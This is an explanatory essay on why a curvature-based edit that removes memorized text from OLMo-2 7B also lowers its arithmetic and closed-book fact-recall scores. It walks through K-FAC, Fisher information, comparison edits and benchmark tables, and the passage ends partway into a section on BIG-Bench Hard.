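# Why removing memorized text from a language model also harms arithmetic and fact recall

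## The finding and three ways to explain it

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict how a text continues. They also memorize some of their training text, and a model given the opening of a memorized passage may produce the rest word for word, which is called recitation. Recitation can expose private data and copyrighted work, so researchers have developed several methods to remove it by editing a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In practice, these edits also harm some other abilities, and which ones they harm may be a clue to how those abilities work.

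In the Goodfire paper *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues edited OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion weights. They deleted the parts of certain weight matrices to which the model's average loss is least sensitive, then measured retention, the score on a task after the edit divided by the score before it. Recitation of memorized text fell to 3–16% of its former level, as intended. Retention was 95–106% for logical reasoning (above 100% means the edited model did better) and 93–99% for open-book questions, where the prompt contains the answer or a text that supports it. It was only 74–86% for closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from its weights alone, and 66–74% for mathematics with a lot of arithmetic.

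The difference between the open-book and closed-book figures is surprising because the questions can be the same. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, is normally closed-book, but it becomes open-book when the tester pastes the relevant Wikipedia page into the prompt. The harm to arithmetic is also surprising, because nobody had aimed the edit at arithmetic. The model may have learned arithmetic by rote, so that removing memorized material removed the arithmetic too. The retention figures don't establish this, for reasons that depend on what the edit changed.

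### Layers, loss and curvature

OLMo-2 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position, and updates these vectors in a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention moves information between positions. In "The capital of France is", for example, it can carry information about "France" to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. The MLP works on one position at a time. Its gate and up matrices compute how strongly each of several thousand neurons responds to the vector at that position (the neuron's activation), and its down matrix turns those activations into a change to the vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe each neuron's contribution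 as one fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's activation.

Described this way, an MLP layer resembles a lookup table, where a pattern switches on an entry and the entry outputs information. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research on fact recall that fits this picture. Attention first gathers the tokens of a name into one position, the MLP layers then act as a database with that name as the key, and later attention selects the attribute needed to answer the question. But many neurons together can also calculate an answer without storing an entry for it. The Goodfire edit changed gate and up matrices in three of the model's 32 MLP layers and left attention unchanged. Since MLP layers can work either way, the location of the edit doesn't settle whether it damaged a lookup table or a calculation.

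The loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts. For one token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next: about 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training moves the weights toward values where the average loss is low. Loss curvature describes the ground around the place where they end up. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer for the paper, offers the picture of a basin that is steep along one axis and nearly level along another. From the bottom, a short step along the first axis raises the loss a lot, while a long step along the second hardly matters. In symbols, if $w$ stands for the trained weights and $d$ for a direction of unit length in which to move them a small distance $t$, then

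$$L(w + t\,d) \approx L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,t^2$$

where $c$ is the curvature in that direction. There is no term in plain $t$ because training has left the slope close to zero.

Earlier work had found that the loss on a single memorized example has high curvature, meaning that a small change to the relevant weights is enough to lose the exact text. Merullo and colleagues instead averaged the loss over a large sample of text, which reverses the relationship, so directions used for memorization have low curvature. Suppose, for illustration, that the sample has a million passages and one direction in the weights serves only to recite one of them. Its curvature is 1,000 on that passage and zero on the rest, so its average is 0.001. Another direction has a curvature of only 1, but on every passage, so its average is 1. Deleting the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore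 remove a great deal of recitation with little harm to anything the model does all the time.

A direction that the model uses for addition can have the same average curvature. If 100 of the million passages contain a sum, and the curvature is 10 on each of them, the average is again 0.001. The model may use this direction for every sum it meets, including sums that weren't in its training data, but an edit based on average curvature treats it exactly like the direction for the stored passage. Goodfire allows for this when it associates low curvature with "memorized content and other rarely-used patterns". Most of the dispute over arithmetic and facts is about how much falls under "other rarely-used patterns".

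### What "memorized" can mean

The word "memorization" adds to the confusion because researchers define it in several ways. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) notes that some definitions are based on exact or approximate text matches and others on differences in loss. A recited paragraph usually counts as memorized under all of them, but whether a fact or a sum counts depends on the definition.

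The usual test for memorization splits a training passage in two, gives the model the first part, and checks whether it produces the second. In the Goodfire experiments on training text, the model was given 64 tokens and had to reproduce the next 48 exactly, so a faithful paraphrase would fail. If the passage is long and idiosyncratic, a model can hardly pass without having stored it.

"Paris is the capital of France" is different because a model may have stored that sentence but can also answer a question whose wording it has never met. Zucchet and colleagues use "memorization" only for the exact sentence and "knowledge" for the fact itself, separate from the form in which the model encountered it. They tested for knowledge with invented biographies, holding back some phrasings for each person and checking whether the model could still fill in the birthplace or employer. *FictionalQA* (2025),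 which presents a dataset for studying the same distinction, labels the two verbatim and factual memorization and reports that models very often learn a fact without being able to recite any document that contains it. Still, the word "France" doesn't imply "Paris", so however flexibly the model uses this fact, the information has to be somewhere in its weights if the prompt doesn't supply it.

With 30 + 60 even that much is uncertain, because the answer follows from a rule. A model that outputs 90 may have stored this sum, or it may have added the numbers. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use addition to argue that producing a training item does not prove memorization. They propose to count bits instead. Let $H(x \mid \theta)$ be the length of the shortest description of an item $x$ for someone who already has a reference model $\theta$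 that captures the general patterns in the data. The memorized part is whatever the trained model $\hat\theta$ saves on top of that:

$$\text{mem}(x) = H(x \mid \theta) - H(x \mid \theta, \hat\theta)$$

Their example is a training item that gives the value of 2 to the power of 100, a 31-digit number. If the reference model can do the arithmetic, it needs almost no extra information to produce the digits, so a trained model that also gets them right has memorized almost nothing by this measure.

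That is a sensible way to decide what to count as memorization, but it leaves the mechanism open. The formula depends only on the probabilities a model assigns to answers, and a model that looks up sums in a complete table can assign the same probabilities as one that adds. A table of small sums would also fit easily in a model. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and each sum takes less than 8 bits, so the answers take up about 65,000 bits. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, so the table would fit into about 18,000 weights, out of seven billion. (A table for ten-digit numbers would need close to 10<sup>20</sup> entries, which no model could hold.) Finding out whether a language model does small sums from a table requires examining the model itself.

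### Three explanations and their predictions

Merullo and colleagues propose that arithmetic and fact recall depend on specialized directions in the weights "regardless of whether those individual datapoints are memorized". They say the arithmetic errors could occur because a model of this size has memorized the problems, or because it needs narrowly used directions to calculate precisely. They acknowledge that they can only speculate about why some tasks are more sensitive than others. Goodfire's explainer leans more toward memorization, describing some mathematical tasks as relying on "memorization-heavy structure" and drawing a comparison with people who know their multiplication tables by heart.

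The difference matters in practice. The explainer quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who would like to remove much of the knowledge from models and keep a "cognitive core". If models memorize sums as they memorize other things, a core without memory will be bad at arithmetic. If the edit instead damaged a calculating mechanism that happened to be nearby, a more precise edit could leave that mechanism intact.

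On the **lookup explanation**, arithmetic and fact recall suffer because the model stores their answers item by item, as it stores memorized text. The losses should then depend on how often each particular item appeared in training, rather than on how often sums or capitals appeared in general. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that recitation rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies of a passage in the training data. A heavily repeated item also contributes to more of the text over which the edit averages, which should protect it. So the model should be more likely to keep 2 + 2 than 67 + 58, and the capital of France than the mayor of a small town. Neighbouring items should also fail more or less independently, so losing 67 + 58 would be no reason to expect the loss of 68 + 58, if both had appeared equally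 often.

Under the **specialised-computation explanation**, the edit damages precise mechanisms that occupy few, rarely used weight components, whether or not the model has stored any of the answers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes roughly this sort of mechanism in a different model, an addition module in layer 18 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model uses the module to add 7 and 9, but also to work out which day comes two days after Friday. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 and converts 14 back to February. An edit that damaged such a module should impair all of these tasks together, whether the sums are common or rare and whether they are written in words or digits. Facts have to be stored somewhere, so for them the supposed damage is to the machinery that finds or reads out the stored item, and many facts should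 fail at once.

These predictions are hard to separate in an experiment because large numbers are both rarer in text and harder to add than small ones. A partly damaged addition mechanism could therefore fail mostly on rare sums, just as a damaged table of memorized sums would. A convincing test has to vary frequency while holding difficulty fixed, or change the format while keeping the sum the same.

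The **coarse-edit explanation** is that the edit harms arithmetic and fact recall because it deletes whatever the chosen layers rarely use. If so, the losses tell us little about how the model does either task, and their pattern should change with the text used to measure curvature, the layers edited and the amount removed. In the invented example above, a sample with a hundred times as many sums would raise the value for the addition direction from 0.001 to 0.1, well above that of the memorized passage, and the same procedure would probably leave the addition direction in place.

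Experiments on much smaller networks provide evidence for this kind of dependence. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could only memorize. They then kept only the directions with the highest average curvature in one layer at a time, using Fisher information, a close relative of loss curvature, as their measure. With about 45 directions left in the first layer, the network was nearly as good as before on ordinary pictures and got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, they could not separate memorization from performance on ordinary pictures, however many directions they kept. In a second experiment, they gave a tenth of the ordinary training images wrong labels. In one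 late layer, the wrong labels separated well from the real task when the researchers measured curvature on correctly labelled images alone, and less well when they used the full mixture. They also analyzed a simple linear model in which a weak but useful feature can end up among the directions that hold memorized noise, so that deleting the noise deletes the feature too. These results don't show that a language model with seven billion weights behaves the same way, and Bernstein and colleagues caution that the separation between layers may look quite different in larger models.

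The specialised-computation and coarse-edit explanations can both be true. OLMo-2 may do arithmetic with a compact, general mechanism, and the edit may have damaged that mechanism because arithmetic was rare in the text sample. The fall in arithmetic performance would then be evidence that the mechanism is narrow and seldom used, but almost no evidence of how it works. A different sample or set of layers might have left the mechanism intact.

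## How the edit finds and deletes weight components

To delete what a model rarely uses, Merullo and colleagues rank the pieces of each weight matrix by their effect on the average loss. A single matrix has tens of millions of weights, so testing the pieces one at a time isn't feasible. Instead, they estimate the ranking from statistics collected while the model processes ordinary text. The ranking doesn't take into account whether a piece is used for memorization, arithmetic or fact recall. They then delete every piece below a cutoff.

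### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Researchers first linked curvature to memorization in single examples, mostly images. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024) put wrong labels on 1% of the images in MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and trained a network until it reproduced every label. They then measured how sharply the loss on each image curves as its pixels change. The mislabelled images were among those with the highest curvature. This makes sense because a 4 labelled as a 9 has many correctly labelled 4s around it. The network can fit it only by making an exception for a small region around it, and a slight change to the image moves it out of that region.

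*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) develops a theory of this link. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image generators, where the average curvature at the training images rose as the model memorized more of them. (The curvature at a single image did not predict how often the model copied it, however.)

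All of these experiments changed the input, while the Goodfire edit changes the weights. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, so changing either one alters the same product. If the loss is very sensitive to that product, it will usually be sensitive to both the input and the weights. Merullo and colleagues treat the difference as unimportant for their argument, which seems reasonable, at least for single examples.

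For the average over many examples they use the Fisher information matrix, $F$. Its value in a direction $d$ is

$$d^\top F d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\big(d\cdot\nabla \log p(y \mid x_n)\big)^2\right]$$

Here $x_n$ is one of the $N$ contexts in the text sample, $y$ is a next token drawn from the model's own prediction, and $\nabla \log p$ is the gradient, which lists how fast the log probability of $y$ changes with each weight. The formula gives the squared rate at which that log probability changes as the weights move along $d$, averaged over tokens and contexts. This equals the average curvature of the loss along $d$ when the next tokens are drawn from the model's own predictions.

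Every term in this average is a square, so no example can contribute a negative amount. Merullo and colleagues write that the sharp directions of individual examples "largely cancel in the average", which can't be right for this matrix. Averaging dilutes them instead, as it diluted the direction in the earlier example that served one passage in a million. Bernstein and colleagues describe it this way, with a suppression factor of about one over the size of the dataset. (The exact matrix of second derivatives can have negative contributions, but the edit doesn't use it.)

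The correction matters for arithmetic and facts because low average curvature indicates only that a direction is rarely used. It would specifically indicate idiosyncratic content if idiosyncratic directions cancelled out in the average, but they are diluted instead.

Bernstein and colleagues also measured what fraction of the training images contributes to each direction. In the first layer of their classifier with 500 memorized noise images, the fraction fell roughly tenfold from the highest-curvature directions to the lowest. Ordinary pictures were the main contributors to the highest-curvature directions and noise images to the lowest, as the dilution account predicts. In the classifier with wrong labels, though, the wrongly and correctly labelled pictures contributed in the same ratio at every level of curvature. A dog picture labelled "cat" presumably uses most of the same directions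 as any other dog picture, so the classifier needn't use separate directions to memorize the wrong label.

Memorized items also partly overlap with one another. When the researchers deleted the nine directions that mattered most for one noise image, accuracy fell only from 84.3% to 83.4% on ordinary test pictures, but from 100% to 75.6% on the noise images as a group. This lends some support to Goodfire's claim that large collections of memorized items share a region of the curvature spectrum.

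When a model is nearly certain of the next token, $y$ is almost always that token, and small changes to the weights barely change its log probability, so the squares in the formula are small. Garg and colleagues saw something similar with images. Curvature rose until the network began to overfit, then fell as its predictions became more certain, so they averaged their measure over the whole of training. The Goodfire edit uses only the finished model, so a passage that OLMo-2 recites with near certainty may add little to the average, even on its own tokens. The same may be true of an arithmetic problem if the model is nearly certain of the answer.

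### K-FAC: two small matrices in place of a huge one

A gate matrix in OLMo-2 7B has roughly 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, or about 40 million weights. Its Fisher matrix would have about 40 million rows and columns, or $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ entries. Nobody can store a matrix that large, let alone find its flattest directions.

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, gets around the problem. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced it to make training faster. It relies on a simple fact about matrix multiplication. Let $a$ be the vector that enters the matrix at one token position, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that comes out. A weight component pairs an input direction $v$ with an output direction $u$: it responds to the part of the input that lies along $v$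 and adds something along $u$. The rate at which the loss changes with the strength of that component is $(u \cdot g)(v \cdot a)$, so its curvature is the average of the square:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(u\cdot g)^2 (v\cdot a)^2\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[(u\cdot g)^2\right]\,\mathbb{E}\left[(v\cdot a)^2\right]$$

The left side is exact and the right side is the K-FAC estimate. By this estimate, a component has high curvature if inputs often extend far along $v$ and the loss is often sensitive to changes along $u$. Both averages on the right can be computed from two matrices, the input covariance $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and the gradient covariance $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. In the example, they have 116 million entries in total. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial, notes that such matrices take little memory to store and little computation to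 use.

Splitting one average into two is valid only if the size of the input and the size of the gradient are unrelated. Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation" and don't expect it to become exact under any realistic assumptions. In a small digit classifier, though, it reproduced the coarse structure of the true Fisher matrix. The approximation can give too low a value to components that matter a great deal on a few tokens and not at all elsewhere, such as those used by rare mechanisms. Bernstein and colleagues computed the exact Fisher matrix for each layer of their much smaller networks and still found memorized content among the flat directions, so the basic effect doesn't depend on K-FAC.

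### From curvature to deletion

Merullo and colleagues first run about 20 million tokens from OLMo's training mixtures through the model, in sequences of 512. At each position, they record the vector $a$ that enters each MLP matrix. They then sample a next token from the model's predicted distribution, treat it as the correct answer, and compute the gradient $g$. They sample this token because using the true next token would give a different matrix from the Fisher, as Martens and Grosse point out. Finally, they average the products $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$ over positions to get $A$ and $G$.

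Next they find the eigenvectors of both matrices. The eigenvectors of $A$ are perpendicular input directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, and the eigenvalue $\mu_j$ is the mean square of the inputs along $v_j$. The eigenvectors of $G$ are output directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which measure how sensitive the loss is to changes along them. With the eigenvectors as the columns of $U_A$ and $U_G$, the weight matrix $W$ becomes

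$$C = U_G^\top W U_A, \qquad W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$$

This step only rewrites the matrix, turning the example's 40 million weights into 40 million coefficients, each of which gives the strength of one weight component.

Each component then gets a score, the product of its two eigenvalues:

$$\Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i \mu_j$$

which is the K-FAC estimate of its curvature. The procedure keeps components from the highest score downward until their scores add up to a chosen fraction $\rho$ of the total, sets every other coefficient to zero, and converts the result back into an ordinary weight matrix. The edited matrix has the same shape as the old one, and no retraining follows.

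A matrix with two inputs and two outputs is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose that $G$ and $A$ both have the eigenvalues 9 and 1, and that the coefficients are as follows:

$$\Pi = \begin{bmatrix} 81 & 9 \\ 9 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{bmatrix}$$

The scores add up to 100. With $\rho = 0.6$, the top component is enough because its score of 81 exceeds 60. The procedure keeps the coefficient 2 and deletes the other three, including the 3, which is the largest in the matrix. The choice therefore depends only on curvature, not on the size of the coefficient. "60% kept" refers to the sum of the scores, so here the procedure keeps only one component in four. The proportion can be far lower when a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest.

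Deleting a coefficient moves the weights by a distance equal to its size, so by the quadratic formula, each deletion raises the loss by roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}^2$. By this estimate, removing the 3 or either of the 1s adds 4.5 to the loss, while removing the 2 adds 162. The procedure chooses well in this case. But if the bottom-right coefficient were 20 instead of 3, deleting it would add 200, more than any other deletion, and the procedure would still delete it.

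A score that included the squared coefficient would avoid this. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an outside project to reproduce the Goodfire result, lists that version as an alternative to compare with the original. *EigenDamage* (2019) had already used curvature-based pruning in this kind of basis to make networks smaller and faster. Ignoring the coefficient's size would be a strange choice if the only aim were to preserve the average loss. It may help remove recitation, though, because a component that is inactive on nearly all text but strongly affects one passage is the kind that reciting a memorized passage would require.

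The formula for the effect of deleting a component gives only a rough estimate. Curvature describes how the loss changes near the trained weights, and Bernstein and colleagues note that setting whole directions to zero can move the weights far from there. Evidence for the edit therefore has to come from its measured effects on a model.

### The settings, and how the researchers chose them

In OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues edited the gate and up matrices of layers 23, 24 and 25, and kept 60% of the total score in each. They left the down matrices and all attention weights unchanged. They chose these settings by searching over thresholds from 60% to 90% and groups of up to three layers from the early, middle and late parts of the model. The 60% threshold was the lowest in that range, so it deletes the most.

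The search required labelled examples of memorized text. The researchers took windows of 112 tokens from Dolma, a public corpus of training text for the OLMo models, and labelled a window as memorized if the model's top prediction was correct at each of the last 48 positions. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,000 passages, half for choosing the settings and half for testing. The method is unsupervised in that the scores come from unlabelled text, but someone without examples of memorized text wouldn't have known which layers to edit or how much to delete. Goodfire acknowledges this and hopes later work can make the choice from dataset statistics alone.

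A small experiment by Bernstein and colleagues suggests why MLP layers are a sensible target. They trained a three-layer transformer to infer a linear rule from number pairs in its prompt. When the training data contained few rules, the model first learned to infer new ones, then lost some of that ability as it memorized the training rules. Keeping only the high-curvature directions of the second layer's MLP improved its performance on new rules, closing about half the gap to its earlier best, but made it worse on the memorized rules. Doing the same to any other part of the network, including attention and the other layers, made it worse on both.

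### Two other edits for comparison

BalancedSubnet (BSN) uses the memorized passages themselves to choose which weights to remove. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* from a simpler method, Subnet, which searches for the weights a model needs to produce those passages and switches them off. Subnet learns a mask that marks individual weights as on or off. Because an on/off choice has no gradient, training adjusts a continuous score for each weight and computes gradients as if the score were never converted to on or off. BSN adds a penalty for choosing weights that other text also needs.

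The penalty makes a large difference. On Pythia 6.9B, another open language model, Subnet cut recitation from 89.3% to 3.2% but raised perplexity from 19.5 to 29.4. BSN cut recitation to 6.5%, with a perplexity of only 22.7. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A value of 19 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 19 equally likely tokens.)

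Merullo and colleagues trained BSN on the same 500 labelled passages they used to choose settings for their own method. BSN's best configuration had a sparsity ratio of 0.0015, so it switched off roughly one or two weights in a thousand.

Merullo and colleagues also tried an edit based on singular value decomposition (SVD), which needs no text to rank the pieces of a matrix. SVD splits a weight matrix into rank-one pieces and orders them by size, and the edit deletes the smallest. The best version had a pruning ratio of 50% for the gate matrix of layer 21 and 0.5% for that layer's up and down matrices. K-FAC's criterion ignores size, but they suggest that ranking by size could still work if a trained matrix responds most strongly to the directions in which its inputs vary most, because the largest pieces would then tend to have high curvature. They did not test this directly.

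### Recitation and perplexity after each edit

The researchers tested each edited model on the 500 held-out Dolma passages and on 512 historical quotes that they had not used for training or for choosing settings. For each quote, the model had to produce the last eight tokens after seeing the rest. They also measured perplexity on ordinary held-out text. They repeated the comparison on the one-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, with 125 held-out Dolma passages and about 650 quotes.

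| Model and edit | Dolma passages recited | Historical quotes recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B, BSN | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| OLMo-2 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, curvature edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B, BSN | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

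All three edits nearly eliminated recitation of the Dolma passages. BSN did much worse than the other two on the quotes, presumably because it had learned which weights are used to recite its training passages rather than memorized text in general. This is good evidence that the curvature edit removes something many memorized texts have in common.

This is weaker evidence that curvature is the best way to find it. On the 7B model, the curvature edit and the SVD edit differ by about seven quotes out of 512, which is too few to mean much, and the SVD edit has slightly lower perplexity. The curvature edit has a clear lead on the quotes only on the 1B model, where it is ahead by 12 percentage points. BSN has the lowest perplexity on that model, so the curvature edit beats BSN on perplexity only on the 7B model.

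More quotes than Dolma passages survived the curvature edit. This may be because eight tokens are easier to get exactly right than 48, and because famous lines appear in many documents, so the directions used to recall them are less diluted. The edited 7B model could still recite the opening of the US Constitution. Given the first words of the first Harry Potter book, it continued with "Privet Drive, London", though the original sentence doesn't mention London.

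The edits also produced different kinds of output. On memorized prompts, the BSN-edited model mostly produced nonsense, often repeating the word "measure". It sometimes did this on ordinary prompts too. For example, it completed "The opposite of up is" with "down" and then began repeating "measure". The curvature edit usually left fluent text that departed from the original. On ordinary text, however, BSN changed the model's most likely next tokens less than the other edits did. The researchers compared each edited model's ten most likely next tokens with those of the original model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. BSN scored 0.97, and the curvature and SVD edits both scored 0.91. This may be because BSN does severe damage in a few places, while the other two edits shift many predictions a little.

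The edits don't fully erase the text they suppress. Changing the position of the prompts doubled the average length of text the model recited exactly after the curvature edit, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and roughly doubled it after BSN and SVD. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some of them back.

The edit made the 7B model worse at ordinary prediction, raising its perplexity by 20%, from 19.04 to 22.84. The unedited 1B model's perplexity is 23.19, so by this measure the edit removed about nine tenths of the larger model's advantage over one with a seventh of its weights. The deleted components therefore contributed a good deal to predicting text that the model had not memorized.

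The vision experiment had a different result. Merullo and colleagues trained a transformer with 86 million weights to classify images, using a large set of photographs in which 10% of the labels were random. They then edited the up and down matrices in the MLPs of its first and last layers, keeping 75% of the total score. On the mislabelled training images, the model gave the memorized label 3.5% of the time after the edit, down from 81.6%, and the true label 66.5% of the time, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. An SVD edit of the same layers suppressed the memorized labels equally well but recovered fewer true ones (58.9%) and barely improved accuracy on new photographs (67.8%).

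Random labels carry no information about other photographs, so forgetting them can only help a classifier. But much of what a language model stores about rare names, dates or numbers is useful for text outside its training data, so deleting it makes the model's predictions worse.

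## Task scores and internal activity before and after the edit

Perplexity is an average over all kinds of text, so the 20% rise after the curvature edit doesn't show which abilities got worse. To find out, Merullo and colleagues ran the original and edited versions of OLMo-2 7B on about a dozen benchmarks using OLMES, an evaluation suite with standard prompts and worked examples. OLMo 2's developers used the same suite. According to their technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), they didn't use three of the benchmarks (GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA) when deciding how to build the model. Tuning is therefore unlikely to have inflated the original scores on those three, although the training data may still have contained similar questions.

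### Scores on the main benchmarks

GSM8K has school-level word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects, and most of the questions have ten options. In PopQA and TriviaQA, the model has to produce a name or other short answer without being given options. OpenBookQA has multiple-choice questions on elementary science, each with a relevant fact that the tester can include in the prompt or leave out.

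| Benchmark | Original (%) | Curvature edit (%) | Retention | BSN (%) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% | 61.0 | 90% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4 | 15.8 | 68% | 22.6 | 97% |
| PopQA (closed-book) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% | 77.9 | 97% |
| TriviaQA (closed-book) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% | 76.6 | 98% |
| TriviaQA with text (open-book) | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% | 70.8 | 93% |
| OpenBookQA with fact (open-book) | 88.8 | 89.4 | 101% | 88.4 | 100% |
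| MMLU-Pro, computer science | 26.1 | 26.3 | 101% | 25.1 | 96% |

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the next generation of these models, supports the original GSM8K score. It lists 67.1 for OLMo 2 7B. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the drop in score after the edit means the edited model solved about 300 fewer than the original.

Merullo and colleagues also wrote SimpleMath, a test of two-digit addition and subtraction. The model sees five solved examples and then the problem, with no other text. In *Surprising*, a post about the paper, Kellogg (2025) describes a bar chart that groups GSM8K, the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions and SimpleMath as mathematics. The first two have retentions of 66% and 68%, so SimpleMath is presumably at the top of the 66–74% range. If so, the edited model gets wrong about a quarter of the sums it used to get right, even though they have no story to interpret and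 need no plan.

The two versions of TriviaQA, one with a passage to read and one without, give the best comparison for fact recall. The original model scored slightly higher without the passage (78.0%) than with it (76.0%), so many of the answers must already have been stored in its weights. The edited model scored seven points higher with the passage than without it. It could no longer recall some of the answers but could still find them in the passage. The score with the passage doesn't measure reading alone, though, because the model can still answer some of the questions from its weights.

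Not everything the model knows suffered as much as PopQA and TriviaQA. When the tester leaves the science fact out of OpenBookQA, the original model scores 80.4% and the edited one 80.0%. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge and also supplies no text, the score fell only from 75.1% to 73.1%. These questions differ from trivia in two ways that could matter. The knowledge is more common, and the right answer is among the options, so the model has to recognize it rather than produce it. The benchmark scores can't separate the two. They do show that "closed-book questions suffer" is too broad a summary, because the large losses are on questions where the model has to produce a specific fact about a named person, place or thing. (Even there the average hides big differences between types of fact.)

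The subjects in MMLU-Pro follow a similar pattern. Retention was lowest in mathematics (68%), chemistry (74%), business (78%) and physics (84%), whose questions often require calculation. Health retained 87%, and the other nine subjects all retained at least 93%. The score in history, which requires a lot of factual knowledge but little calculation, fell from 34.7% to 33.1%.

Some of these losses look smaller than they are because the scores include lucky guesses. With ten options, random guessing scores about 10%. The mathematics score fell from 13.4 points above that level before the edit to 5.8 points above it afterwards, so the model retained 44% of its above-chance score, compared with 68% of its full score. In chemistry, the edited model scored 12.0%, little better than guessing.

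Merullo and colleagues point to the computer science score as a sign that skills close to mathematics remained intact. This is weak evidence, because there are only 410 computer science questions and the rise from 26.1% to 26.3% is one more correct answer. The original model also did poorly on them, so a moderate loss would be hard to see.

### What the comparison with BSN rules out

A damaged model might do badly at arithmetic simply because one wrong digit makes an answer wrong, whereas a slightly odd choice of word usually does no harm. If so, any edit that raised perplexity by a similar amount would lower the mathematics scores about as much.

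BSN raised the 7B model's perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did. But after BSN, the model kept 97% of its MMLU-Pro mathematics score, 90% of its GSM8K score, and 97–98% of its scores on the closed-book questions. So general damage, at least as measured by perplexity, doesn't explain the losses after the curvature edit.

On TriviaQA, the curvature edit did more harm to the closed-book version (83% retention, against 95% for open-book), while BSN did more harm to the open-book version (93%, against 98% for closed-book). This suggests that closed-book questions aren't just more fragile in general, because both edits should then have harmed them more.

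BSN harmed performance more than the curvature edit did on some tasks. Two of these are in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks that were difficult for language models in 2022. After BSN, the score for putting adjectives in the correct order fell from 77.2% to 58.8%, and the score for judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible fell from 84.0% to 66.4%. The curvature edit lowered these scores by 4.4 and 0.8 points. On sorting words alphabetically, BSN lowered the score from 13.6% to almost zero, while the curvature edit left it unchanged.

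Even with perplexity matched, the two edits differ in many other ways. The BSN-edited model could still recite most of the historical quotes, so BSN removed less memorized text of the kind it hadn't trained on. A supporter of the lookup explanation could argue that BSN spared arithmetic because it left most stored items alone. The difference in arithmetic could also come from the layers edited, the amount removed, or the use of curvature to choose what to remove. The SVD edit would have been a closer match, since it suppressed about as many quotes as the curvature edit, but the benchmark tables cover only BSN and the curvature edit.

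BSN's penalty for harming other text may also matter. Sakarvadia and colleagues developed the method partly on tiny transformers trained on number sequences. To get each next number, they multiplied the previous one by a constant, added another constant and took the remainder after division. In a small share of the training sequences, they randomly changed some numbers by one, so the model could reproduce those sequences only by memorizing them. In a four-layer model, BSN reduced recitation of the altered sequences from 34.7% to 0.06%, while accuracy on new sequences fell only from 97.0% to 96.1%. Subnet, the version without the penalty, lowered accuracy to 92.8%.

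The result from that model shows that an edit can remove memorized number sequences without removing the ability to calculate. But the model used its rule for calculating constantly, since it had nothing else to learn. In OLMo-2, arithmetic is a small part of a very large body of training text, and it may share more of its weights with memorized material.

### Arithmetic inside a reasoning benchmark

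GSM8K differs from a logic benchmark in many ways besides arithmetic, such as question length, answer format and the model's score before the edit. BIG-Bench Hard allows a closer comparison because it includes both arithmetic and logic tasks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, counts 6,511 questions, with up to 250 per task. Two of the 23 tasks come in three sizes, which makes 27 separate scores.

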